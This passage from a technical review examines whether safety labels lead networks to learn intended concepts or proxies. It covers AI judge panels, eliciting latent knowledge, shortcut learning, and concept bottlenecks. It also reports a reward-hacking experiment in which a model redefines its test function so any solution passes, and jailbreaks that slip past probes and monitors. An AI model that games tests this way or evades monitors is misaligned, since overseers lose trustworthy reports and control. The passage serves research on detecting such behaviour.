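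When programs make different mistakes, combining their votes can help considerably. Ratner and colleagues trained a neural network to find relationships between people, places and organisations in news articles. Combining the votes statistically, instead of using the first program that gave an answer, raised precision from 38% to 47%, while the share of true relationships found fell by about one percentage point. The researchers suggest that this reduced the network's tendency to learn the biases of individual programs.

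Users can also tell the model that certain labelling functions are near-duplicates, or that one tends to reinforce another. This improved results on a disease-tagging task, but it depends on users recognizing these dependencies. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) reports that labelling functions are often dependent in practice, though some methods assume they are independent. Adding dependencies as a precaution is also risky. In *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) found that even a sensible-looking set can cause substantial errors if it includes dependencies that do not exist.

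### Panels of AI labellers

Developers increasingly use language models as labellers, and these models often make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten AI judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, to choose the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

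More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three are worth about 1.4 independent judges. They shared mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also tested nine models, asking whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Scored against the majority answer of 100 people, the nine models together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

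Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. One method Kohli tested, a 1979 procedure by Dawid and Skene, relies on the same kind of independence as the basic version of data programming.

In Kohli's comparison, question difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall. This makes it less likely that the models shared errors simply because they found the same questions difficult. The errors also suggest a bias toward "contradiction", which made up about half of the wrong answers when all nine models were wrong, although it was the right answer for only 16.5% of the questions.

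Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between judges from one company and judges from several, at least among the most capable models. Both studies found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, so choosing the best available labellers may also mean choosing ones that make similar errors.

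Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues tested labels for a reserved location or identified which features of the text caused the shared errors. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) names two likely candidates from earlier research, which are that models tend to favour the first option and longer options. If AI labellers were also more likely to mark long passages as deceptive, length would enter the labelled average just as hostility does in A's.

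A low correlation between judges does not prove that their labels are unbiased. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions get worse. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, therefore allows that judges may agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias, and it updates the probability of each explanation as new judgments arrive.

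### When a biased model teaches a stronger one

A model trained on a weaker model's labels might avoid reproducing their errors. In many experiments, a strong pretrained "student" has outperformed its weaker "teacher", a result called *weak-to-strong generalization*. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, examined whether this still happens when the data contain a correlated proxy.

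A standard example is telling cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the background is a good proxy for the animal. Photographs that break this pattern, such as a cow on sand, are the minority group. Liu and colleagues call the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data η_ℓ, and its share of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student η_u. (Both are fixed shares, unlike the probability η(x) used earlier.)

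Their theory gives exact formulas for a simplified regression problem with very large datasets. The formulas are simplest if the teacher and student represent the background in unrelated ways, the student has plenty of examples, and half of the test examples belong to the minority. Apart from a shared constant, the errors are then

teacher's error = k + S(½ − η_ℓ)²

student's error = 1 + S(η_u − η_ℓ)²

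S measures how far apart the two groups lie in the teacher's representation, relative to the variation within each group. The number k is at least 2 and is larger when the teacher mixes more background information into its representation of the animal.

If η_u = η_ℓ, the last term in the student's error disappears and the student always does better than its teacher. Otherwise, the student's error grows with the square of the difference between the two shares. Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data but 10% of the student's. The last term is then 0.09S for the student and 0.01S for the teacher, so the student does worse whenever S is greater than 12.5(k − 1), and giving it more of the teacher's labels would not help.

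A student that largely ignores the teacher's background features learns the teacher's average answer across the backgrounds it sees. That average is most reliable when the backgrounds are mixed as they were in the teacher's training data. With a different mixture, the teacher's mistakes no longer average out, and the student learns the remaining error.

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four image datasets, using teachers and students chosen from five pretrained vision models. Each dataset paired a concept with a proxy: type of bird with land or water background, age with gender, object with background, and cat or dog with indoor or outdoor scene. They kept the pretrained models fixed and trained only a final classifier on top of each.

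When the teacher had learned from balanced data, students improved as their own data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from the original, heavily unbalanced data, students with equally unbalanced data still outperformed it on all four datasets. But students became less accurate as their data became more balanced, so their advantage over the teacher shrank. Liu and colleagues also propose a way to retrain the student that recovers some of the lost accuracy.

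This result is a reason for caution about examples that separate a concept from its proxy. Cows on sand should help a student distinguish the animal from the background, but a biased teacher is likely to mislabel them, just as a model trained on labeller A's labels might mislabel friendly lies.

The condition η_u = η_ℓ gives the company limited protection. The theory assumes that the teacher's training labels contain only random errors and that the teacher can represent the right answer, so its mistakes come from having too little data. A teacher trained on A's labels could learn A's bias however much data it had, and matching the two shares would not remove that bias.

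### A labeller who can be fooled

In the cases so far, the labeller missed friendly lies through inattention. Some lies may be convincing enough to fool even a careful labeller, in which case e(x) is 0. The reweighting described earlier then fails, because there are no labelled examples of these lies to count more heavily.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this problem with a thought experiment. An AI controls a vault that protects a diamond, and another part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. To predict the camera image correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere. Developers therefore train a "reporter" to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People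 provide the training answers after watching the video and seeing what the AI did.

Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* answers according to what the system represents as true. The *human simulator* gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. The two give identical answers in simple cases, where people can tell what happened, but differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

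If people mislabel even a few such cases, the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator, because it reproduces their mistakes while the direct translator is penalized for correct answers. Only systematic errors give the simulator this advantage. If a labeller occasionally clicks the wrong button, nothing in the text or video predicts the slip, so the simulator cannot reproduce it.

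For a reserved location, the corresponding proxy is "seems deceptive to the labeller". The company can rule out hostility by labelling friendly lies correctly, but the labeller will, by definition, mislabel any example that separates "deceptive" from "seems deceptive to the labeller". More labels from the same labeller would therefore favour the proxy, and so would a vote among several labellers who are fooled by the same lies.

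People who don't have to infer the truth from the example could supply better labels. A person who forged an invoice, for example, can label it correctly even if it would fool everyone else. Christiano and colleagues consider a version of this in which one person secretly tampers with the camera and then provides the answers. Those answers rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who thinks of every trick a person could devise. That reporter would still fail on tricks that no person could understand. This limitation matters less to a company concerned with ordinary fraud than to one worried about deception by an AI more capable than its staff.

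It is unclear how many systematic errors would move the location to a proxy. Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They think data errors are probably more manageable than the original problem, that even perfect answers may not distinguish the two reporters.

Their argument is strongest when training pushes a capable model to match every label. Anchoring pushes the model much less to do this, because its loss depends only on the average labelled activation. If only a few of a hundred labelled examples were convincing lies, the average would be almost the same whether the labels tracked "deceptive" or "seems deceptive to the labeller", and the location could end up representing either.

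## If the labels are correct, which of two correlated features does a network use?

Suppose the company replaces its labeller with one who never makes a mistake. Correct labels rule out only the properties that contradict them. If almost every message labelled deceptive is hostile and almost every one labelled honest is friendly, hostility fits the labels nearly as well as deception does, and the choice between them depends on the network. Researchers have studied this choice mostly in classifiers, which learn to predict a label from an input. They call the intended feature the *core* feature and the unwanted one a *shortcut*.

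*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains the choice with two quantities. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it gives the right label on its own. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hostility is probably more available than deception, because a few insults are enough to identify it, whereas recognizing a lie usually requires comparing a claim with other information the model has.

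### A less reliable feature can win

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set the two quantities separately. Each example belonged to one of two classes and had two hidden numbers, the core feature and the shortcut, which both tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The sign of the core feature matched the class 90% of the time. They made the network's input, a list of 100 numbers, by multiplying each feature by its own random direction and by a scale, then adding the results. A larger scale made a feature more available without changing how well it predicted the class.

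Hermann and colleagues trained each network on 3,200 examples and tested it on 900 combinations of the two features, including many in which the features indicated opposite classes. Because the features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would rely partly on the shortcut. They therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier would, which they call *shortcut bias*.

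When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the shortcut was only 85% predictive but had 64 times the scale of the core feature, they still relied on it too much. The bias toward the larger-scale feature was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks had little of it, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

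A theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer supports the same conclusion. A linear network shows no bias towards the more available feature. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is its average distance from zero within each class, in standard deviations. A 90% predictive feature has μ = 1.28 and an 85% predictive one has μ = 1.04, so the ReLU network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature's scale is more than 1.24 times the other's. This figure is only a rough guide because the derivation relies on several approximations, including tightly clustered data.

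The same thing happened when Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The classifier relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable guide. In photographs of birds against land or water, the background influenced the classifier more than was justified by how well it predicted the class. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour made the classifier more accurate on birds whose background did not match their class.

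Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen (2020) earlier found a related *simplicity bias*. As Hermann and colleagues summarize it, when two image features were equally predictive of the label, networks usually came to represent the one that was easier to decode with a linear probe before training. In some cases, networks relied on a feature with a simple linear relation to the label even when a feature with a complicated relation was more predictive.

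*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and argues that any definition has to compare one feature with another. Hostility is a shortcut only because the company wanted to detect deception. If it had wanted to detect hostility, the same network would have learned the right feature.

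These experiments used classifiers, but availability also affects anchoring, at least in the simplified model where training only rotates fixed features. In the earlier comparison of two labellers, perfect labels would have produced a direction 37° from deception, assuming that deception and hostility shift an activation equally far. If hostility shifts it twice as far, the direction is 57° from deception and closer to hostility, even with perfect labels.

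### Does anchoring early favour what the network learns first?

Fraser and Wielopolski anchor concepts early because networks form much of their structure early and are hard to reshape later. But that early structure may favour proxies, because a language model's activations early in training probably reflect which words a text contains better than whether its claims are true. If the anchor is already active then, training can reduce its penalty most quickly by turning activations for hostile wording towards the reserved direction v.

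The anchor's pull weakens as an activation nears v, so once hostility has brought a labelled lie's activation close to v, the anchor hardly moves it. When the model later learns to represent deception, the anchor does little to align that representation with v. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) give a theoretical account of something similar in classifiers, where training can capture some predictive features and leave others unused.

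This is an inference that none of the anchoring experiments described earlier tested. The colour networks could not have shown the effect, because they received the amounts of red, green and blue directly, and no easier feature accompanied red. An early preference for hostility might also fade, because the prediction loss keeps changing the activations and a repulsive term could push unlabelled hostile messages away from v. Starting the anchor later has a drawback too, since the model might already represent deception in several places by then. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same labels with several starting times for the anchor, then compare how v responds to friendly lies and angry truths.

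### Concepts tied to single units

Developers assigned concepts to chosen parts of a network well before anchoring. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict a set of named concepts, such as "bone spurs" in an x-ray, and then use only those predictions to produce an answer, such as the severity of arthritis. Each concept has its own unit, and the training images are labeled with the concepts. These labels provide far more supervision than anchoring uses, yet the units often represent something other than their named concept.

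In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee arthritis using a single concept unit. They compared each one with a model given the concept's true value. If the unit carried only its concept, the first model should not do better. But when they trained the concept and the grade together, the first model's error was 0.44 to 0.50 across the ten concepts they tried, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the model given the true value.

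The unit must therefore have carried other information about the arthritis. Researchers call this *leakage*. It was possible because the unit output a continuous number, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that such a number can encode more than the probability that a concept is present. When Margeloiu and colleagues trained the two stages separately, the advantage mostly disappeared. Anchoring is more like joint training, because the prediction loss and the anchor shape the same activations.

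Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction, on a model that identified birds. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. They warn that saliency methods may not suit these models. However, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that predictions of different bird concepts relied on the same parts of the image.

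The bird labels may partly explain this result. Every photograph of a species had the same concept labels, so "has spotted wings" and "belongs to a species with spotted wings" fit the labels equally well. A network that recognized the species from its overall shape could predict the wing pattern without using the wings.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation with pictures of three playing cards, where every label was correct. In two versions of the data, the cards appeared in many combinations, and for most cards 70–80% of the positive contributions to the prediction came from the right card. In a third version, each type of poker hand always contained the same three cards, so the two and four of hearts always appeared together. For most cards, the right card's share was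 much lower in this version.

The problem did not show up in the networks' accuracy. They identified cards correctly 99.99% of the time in the third version, slightly more often than in the other two. The test images contained the same fixed hands, so a network could identify the two of hearts from the presence of the four.

The exceptions were mostly cards that appeared in more than one hand, such as the four of clubs. However, the five of diamonds appeared in three different hands, and its saliency map still highlighted the five of clubs when the two cards appeared together. A few examples that separate two correlated features can make the right one learnable without ensuring that the network uses it.

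Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage of information about the final task separately from leakage between concepts. Leakage between concepts would occur if the company's deception location also encoded hostility. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a related distinction from information theory. A representation is *sufficient* if it keeps all the information about a variable and *minimal* if it keeps nothing else. Sufficiency corresponds closely to coverage, and minimality to exclusivity. A loss that rewards only correct concept predictions encourages sufficiency but doesn't enforce minimality.

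*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, it is unclear in what sense leakage makes a model less interpretable, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This is a reasonable defence of leakage in a model built to explain its answers, but it is less helpful to a developer who plans to ablate a concept's location, because ablation also removes whatever has leaked in.

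Adding a loss to separate concepts may not stop a network from using the proxy either. Sheth and Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add a loss that draws together the activations of examples with the same concept label and pushes those with different labels towards right angles. This improved their models' classification of images of birds and other animals. But if every labelled lie is hostile and every labelled truth is friendly, separating hostile from friendly messages satisfies this loss just as well as separating lies from truths.

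### What 40% random noise did to bird concepts

Wrong labels can also severely damage a model without any proxy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label in the bird data with a fixed probability. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model's accuracy at naming the species fell from 74.3% to 4.0%, and a score for how well its internal representations matched the true concepts fell from 84.3% to 58.4%.

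This is consistent with the earlier argument that random errors shorten the signal without turning it, because flipping 40% of the labels shortens it drastically for a rare concept. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a bird with a yellow tail. After the flips, 60 of them keep the label and 360 photographs of other birds gain it, so only 14% of the labelled photographs show a yellow tail. By the earlier formula, the difference between the labelled average and the overall average shrinks to about 5% of what perfect labels would give. Chance patterns in a limited set of photographs can easily overwhelm a difference that small.

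The drop to 4.0% also overstates how much the model's concept predictions worsened. Accuracy on individual concepts fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%, but naming one of 200 species requires many of them to be right at once. Accuracy fell to 39.6% on about 23% of the concepts and stayed at 98.6% on the rest. The concepts that got worse were usually the most important for recognizing a species. Park and colleagues suggest that the noise made rare but informative concepts harder to learn.

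Noise had also damaged the final stage. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the model trained with 40% noise still classified only 53.1% of the birds correctly. A company that finds its labels were poor may therefore have to repair both the location that holds a concept and the layers that use it.

The flips were independent of everything else in the photographs, so this study shows how random noise weakens a concept but doesn't show whether a proxy replaces it. Park and colleagues also tested concept labels that were wrong only when the species label was wrong, but they acknowledge that real errors may follow more complicated patterns.

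### When a hundred labels are enough

Research on *disentanglement* offers more encouraging evidence about small numbers of labels. It aims to train networks to represent each property of an image, such as shape, colour or size, in its own latent dimension. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) trained over 52,000 models on four sets of images, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled examples. Many of these models were trained with a penalty that tied each property to a latent dimension chosen in advance.

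A hundred labels covered between 0.01% and 0.5% of the images, depending on the dataset. Locatello and colleagues compared training on these labels with using them only to choose the best of several models trained without labels. Training on them gave the best result in 70.5% of comparisons. They then made the labels less precise:

| 100 labels per dataset | Comparisons won by training on the labels |
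|---|---|
| Exact values for every property | 70.5% |
| Each value had a 10% chance of being random | 67.5% |
| At most five coarse values per property | 64.8% |
| Only two properties labelled | 50.0% |

These figures compare two uses of the labels, so they do not measure how good the models were. Locatello and colleagues also measured that directly and found that imprecise labels did little harm. The last row is closest to the company's situation, because the company labels only deception. In that row, training on 100 labels had no advantage over using them to choose a model, but with 1,000 labels, training did better in 62.6% of comparisons.

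The data in these experiments were unusually helpful because the properties varied independently. A large object was as likely to be red as a small one, so no property could serve as a proxy for another.

### What happens when the properties are correlated

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) removed that advantage by training 4,260 models on images in which two properties were correlated. In one set, the properties were an object's size and the angle from which it was seen. When the correlation was strong, one latent dimension typically increased as size and angle increased together, and another encoded departures from that trend, so neither dimension represented size or angle alone.

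The usual training objective encourages this because it assumes that the latent dimensions vary independently, but size and angle do not. Träuble and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, a model can match correlated data perfectly only if its dimensions mix the properties.

They then tried to separate size and angle in the finished models by fitting a linear formula that converted the two mixed dimensions into estimates of each property. They fitted it on a small set of images with known sizes and angles. The table gives their entanglement score, which is lower when the properties are easier to tell apart. Without correlation, the score for this pair was 0.08.

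| Labelled images | Strong correlation | Moderate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With the strong correlation, this method removed about 70% of the extra entanglement using 100 labels, but only about 77% using 10,000. The linear formula also failed in some other cases, such as when one of the properties was a category with no natural order.

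Träuble and colleagues got better results by training models on pairs of images that differed in only one property, without indicating which one. These models often separated the properties perfectly, even under strong correlation. Small changes in the one property were enough, so the pairs didn't have to include unusual combinations, such as a very large object at an angle typical of small ones.

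Standard disentanglement scores would not have revealed the problem, because they average over all the properties and most pairs were unaffected. The scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger. Träuble and colleagues saw the mixing clearly only when they examined the correlated pair separately.

The two studies tested different conditions, so their results on how much a few labels can achieve don't necessarily conflict. Locatello and colleagues studied independent properties and used the labels during training, whereas Träuble and colleagues studied correlated properties and used the labels after training. Neither study tested the combination in the company's model, where anchoring would have to place a concept during training, using a few labels, while a proxy is correlated with it.

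The labels Träuble and colleagues used in their repair also contained more information than the company's would. Each labelled image came with separate values for size and angle, so the formula could learn what distinguished them, whereas the label "deceptive" doesn't indicate whether a message is hostile. Their success with 100 labels is therefore better evidence for labelling both the concept and its likely proxy than for labelling the concept alone.

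### When a model must learn the intended meaning

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) works out when training is guaranteed to produce the intended concepts. Its definition requires each learned concept to match exactly one true concept, apart from reversible changes such as renaming its values. The model's final stage must undo those changes and apply the correct rule. A model that fits the training data perfectly but doesn't meet this definition has learned a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

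In one example from Bortolotti and colleagues, a network is given two handwritten digits and has to decide whether their sum is odd, without labels for the digits themselves. It can answer perfectly by recognizing only whether each digit is odd or even, without distinguishing a 3 from a 7. When the task was to give the sum itself, an ordinary concept bottleneck model learned to identify the digits with a score of 0.99 out of 1. When it only had to decide whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.09 on identifying the digits but still scored 0.90 on the task. Bortolotti and colleagues interpret this result as simplicity bias, because the model merged digits that the task did not require it to distinguish.

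To get their guarantee, they consider every pairing of a concept assignment with a final rule that gives the right answer for all the combinations in the training data. If the only such pairings are the intended solution and its harmless variants, the concepts in any model that fits the data perfectly must have the intended meaning. The proof also assumes that the input determines the true concepts, that those concepts determine the answer, and that the final stage gains nothing by spreading probability across several concepts.

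A task can have many shortcuts. With digits from 0 to 4 and a known final rule, the odd-or-even task has 64. If the model must also learn the rule, the task has about 100,000.

By the same logic, the company's 200 messages cannot guarantee that the location holds deception, because "hostile in tone" also fits every label. In theory, a single correctly labelled friendly lie would rule out "hostile in tone". In practice, one example would hardly change the result, because networks rarely fit every label exactly and the anchor loss depends only on an average.

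Labelling every concept correctly guarantees that the model learns the right concepts, but later layers may still use the wrong ones. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which both digits were even, both were odd, or an odd digit came before an even one, then tested it on pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. Without digit labels, the model scored 0.01, because it had learned a rule that worked only for the combinations it had seen. With every digit labelled, it still scored only 0.40. The score reached 0.97 when they also trained the final stage directly on the true digits and the correct answers.

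A language model could fail in the same way. If deception and hostility almost always occurred together in training, later layers might rely on a representation of hostility elsewhere in the network, even though the reserved location represented deception correctly. A monitor reading the reserved location would then work as intended, but suppressing that location might do little to change the model's behaviour.

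## What has happened when safety labels were used in language models?

Few researchers have placed a safety concept in a language model and then checked whether the model had learned a proxy instead. In the closest case, a small 2026 experiment, an independent researcher applied gradient routing to reward hacking without labelling any of the model's answers.

The model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and it learned to solve programming problems on a benchmark from *Steering RL Training* (2025). The benchmark has a loophole. The model can redefine the function that tests its solution, so that any solution passes. The researcher took about 20 pairs of solutions, one cheating and one clean, ran them through the model and averaged the differences:

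hacking direction = average of (activation on the cheating solution − activation on the clean one)

This direction replaced the labeller in sorting the model's attempts during training. What the model learned from apparent cheats went into a *quarantine adapter*, a small removable set of extra weights. A second adapter held what the model was meant to keep. The researcher then removed the quarantine adapter and measured how often the remaining model cheated.

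| Direction used for routing | Cheating after removal |
|---|---|
| Cheating versus clean solutions | 0.000 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

The vampire direction was a placebo. It has nothing to do with programming or cheating, yet it worked as well as the real one.

The cause was a shortcut the researcher took to save time. Qwen3-4B is slow to discover the loophole, so for the first 30 training steps the researcher added about four cheating solutions from another source to each batch of 32. The model wrote the rest of each batch itself. "Cheating" and "written by someone else" therefore described almost the same examples, and the second property is much easier to detect. If two groups of activations lie far apart, many unrelated directions will separate them to some extent. The researcher concluded that the batches should also have included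 clean solutions from the outside source.

The deployed model stopped cheating and did not resume after the injections ended. Absorption may explain this, because the quarantine adapter had already learned the trick from the injected examples. If so, routing worked in this run even though the routing rule did not detect cheating. A developer who looked only at the final cheating rate would have credited the hacking direction.

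The comparison with the random direction is less reliable. The evaluations used 32 prompts, so a rate of 0.094 means three cheats, and zero cheats is consistent with a true rate as high as 9%. Unlike the other two directions, the random one also lay outside the part of the activation space that the adapters used.

### Without the injected solutions

The researcher next collected cheating and clean solutions that the model had written itself, and tested how well various directions told them apart. The score was

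F = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

where P is the share of flagged solutions that really cheat and R is the share of cheats that the direction flags. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to P. A rule with P and R both at 0.45 scores 0.45.

| Where the direction was measured | Hand-written pairs | Pairs the model wrote | Vampires versus werewolves | Fitted to true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
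| Residual stream | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Gradients of the weights | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

No direction made from example pairs reached a score of 0.5, and in the gradients the placebo scored higher than the hand-written pairs. Full training runs confirmed that these directions were too imprecise for routing. Even a direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69, so better pairs would not have solved the whole problem. The scores are also noisy, since at the adapter output the direction fitted to true labels scored lower than one made without them.

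The researcher favoured precision, believing that missed cheats harm routing less than false alarms do, and wrongly wrote that the gradient-routing papers had varied only missing labels. Shilov and colleagues also varied false positives in their Spanish experiment, although they chose them at random.

In a later version, the researcher dropped the routing rule and used the hacking direction only to set the adapters' starting weights. The quarantine adapter started out biased towards cheating and the other adapter away from it, and the researcher hoped that absorption would then concentrate the cheating in the quarantine adapter. With both adapters in place, the model cheated at a rate of 0.529. Removing the quarantine adapter cut the rate by 63%, to 0.195, and the model still solved 17% of the problems.

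A control run reversed the two starting tilts, which should have put most of the cheating in the deployed adapter if the tilt decided where cheating went. After the other adapter was removed, the model cheated at a rate of 0.22, barely more than with the original tilts, and solved 15% of the problems. The researcher sees some effect of the tilt in this comparison, but the more cautious reading is that much of the reduction in cheating came from deleting half of the new weights, whatever they contained. The experiments used one model, a single graphics card and 30 or 40 training steps per run, so the positive result needs repeating. The placebo result needs less support, because one unrelated direction that works is enough to show that the test could not identify the concept.

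### Probes that recognize the dataset

Probes show what a set of safety labels picks out from a model's activations, but not where training will put a concept. Many safety datasets take their harmful examples from one collection and their harmless examples from another, which repeats, on a larger scale, the mistake made with the injected solutions.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag harmful requests. Each probe was a standard classifier trained on the last-layer activation at the end of each request, in models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections. The researchers then kept the harmless training set and tested the probes on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests not used in training. Across fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probes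 caught between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench. Probes on larger models were no more reliable. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was 99.4% accurate on new requests from the same collections it was trained on, but caught 0.4% of AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers that only count words and short phrases. Within the original collections, most of these were more than 95% accurate, almost as good as the probes. High accuracy on familiar data therefore gives little reason to think that a probe detects harmfulness itself.

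To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They also had it paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing. The table gives the results for probes trained and tested on the AdvBench collection.

| Model | Original: correctly called harmful | Harmless rewrite: correctly called harmless | Paraphrased rewrite: correctly called harmless |
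|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified about three quarters of the bread requests as harmful. (One passage of the paper implies that the rewrites were scored the opposite way, but the paper's account of the paraphrases makes sense only with the scoring used here.) Vocabulary also affected the probes, which misclassified 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

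Wang and colleagues take the recovery on paraphrases as proof that the probes depend on instructional phrasing. Part of the recovery may instead occur because paraphrases are less similar to the probes' harmful training examples. The results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that the probes classify almost anything unlike those examples as harmless. Under either explanation, the probes had learned to recognize a style of request.

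When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models correctly classified 96.5–99.8% of the harmful requests and almost all of the harmless ones. The models therefore had the information needed to judge harmfulness, but the probe still learned something else from the labels.

### Harmful, or likely to be refused?

A safety label can also fail to separate two concepts that both matter. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so in ordinary data "harmful" and "about to be refused" describe nearly the same examples. Researchers found a direction that controls refusal and often treated it as a measure of harmfulness.

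*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal using harmful requests that the model had mistakenly accepted and harmless ones it had mistakenly refused. The paper examined activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the formatting that follows it, just before the reply. At the end of the request, activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the formatting, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second.

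*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that this evidence alone is not conclusive, because the model might have misclassified the accepted requests as harmless by the time it reached the second point. Both points would then reflect harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a direction at each point and steered the model with it. They changed the task so that the model had to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not.

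When asked about making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence on its own that the refusal direction doesn't represent harm, because a push towards refusing would favour the word "No" anyway. The slides by Zhao and colleagues give stronger evidence. When asked about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". A direction that represented harm should have made the model more certain that a bomb is dangerous. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, so they were roughly 84° apart.

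A company that wants to reserve a location for "harmful request" may place refusal there instead if it labels ordinary refused requests and anchors the activations just before the reply. Suppressing that location would then make the model more willing to help with a bomb. A monitor that reads the location would also have trouble with some *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because they reduce the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. With the model Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

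Harmfulness may not be a single direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. That consistency probably makes refusal, the proxy, easier to place with few labels than harmfulness, the intended concept.

### What deception probes respond to

Honest falsehoods are a good test of a deception probe because they are untrue but not meant to mislead. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, wrote several kinds and used them to test two existing probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One probe was trained on statements made under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-play in which characters had a reason to lie.

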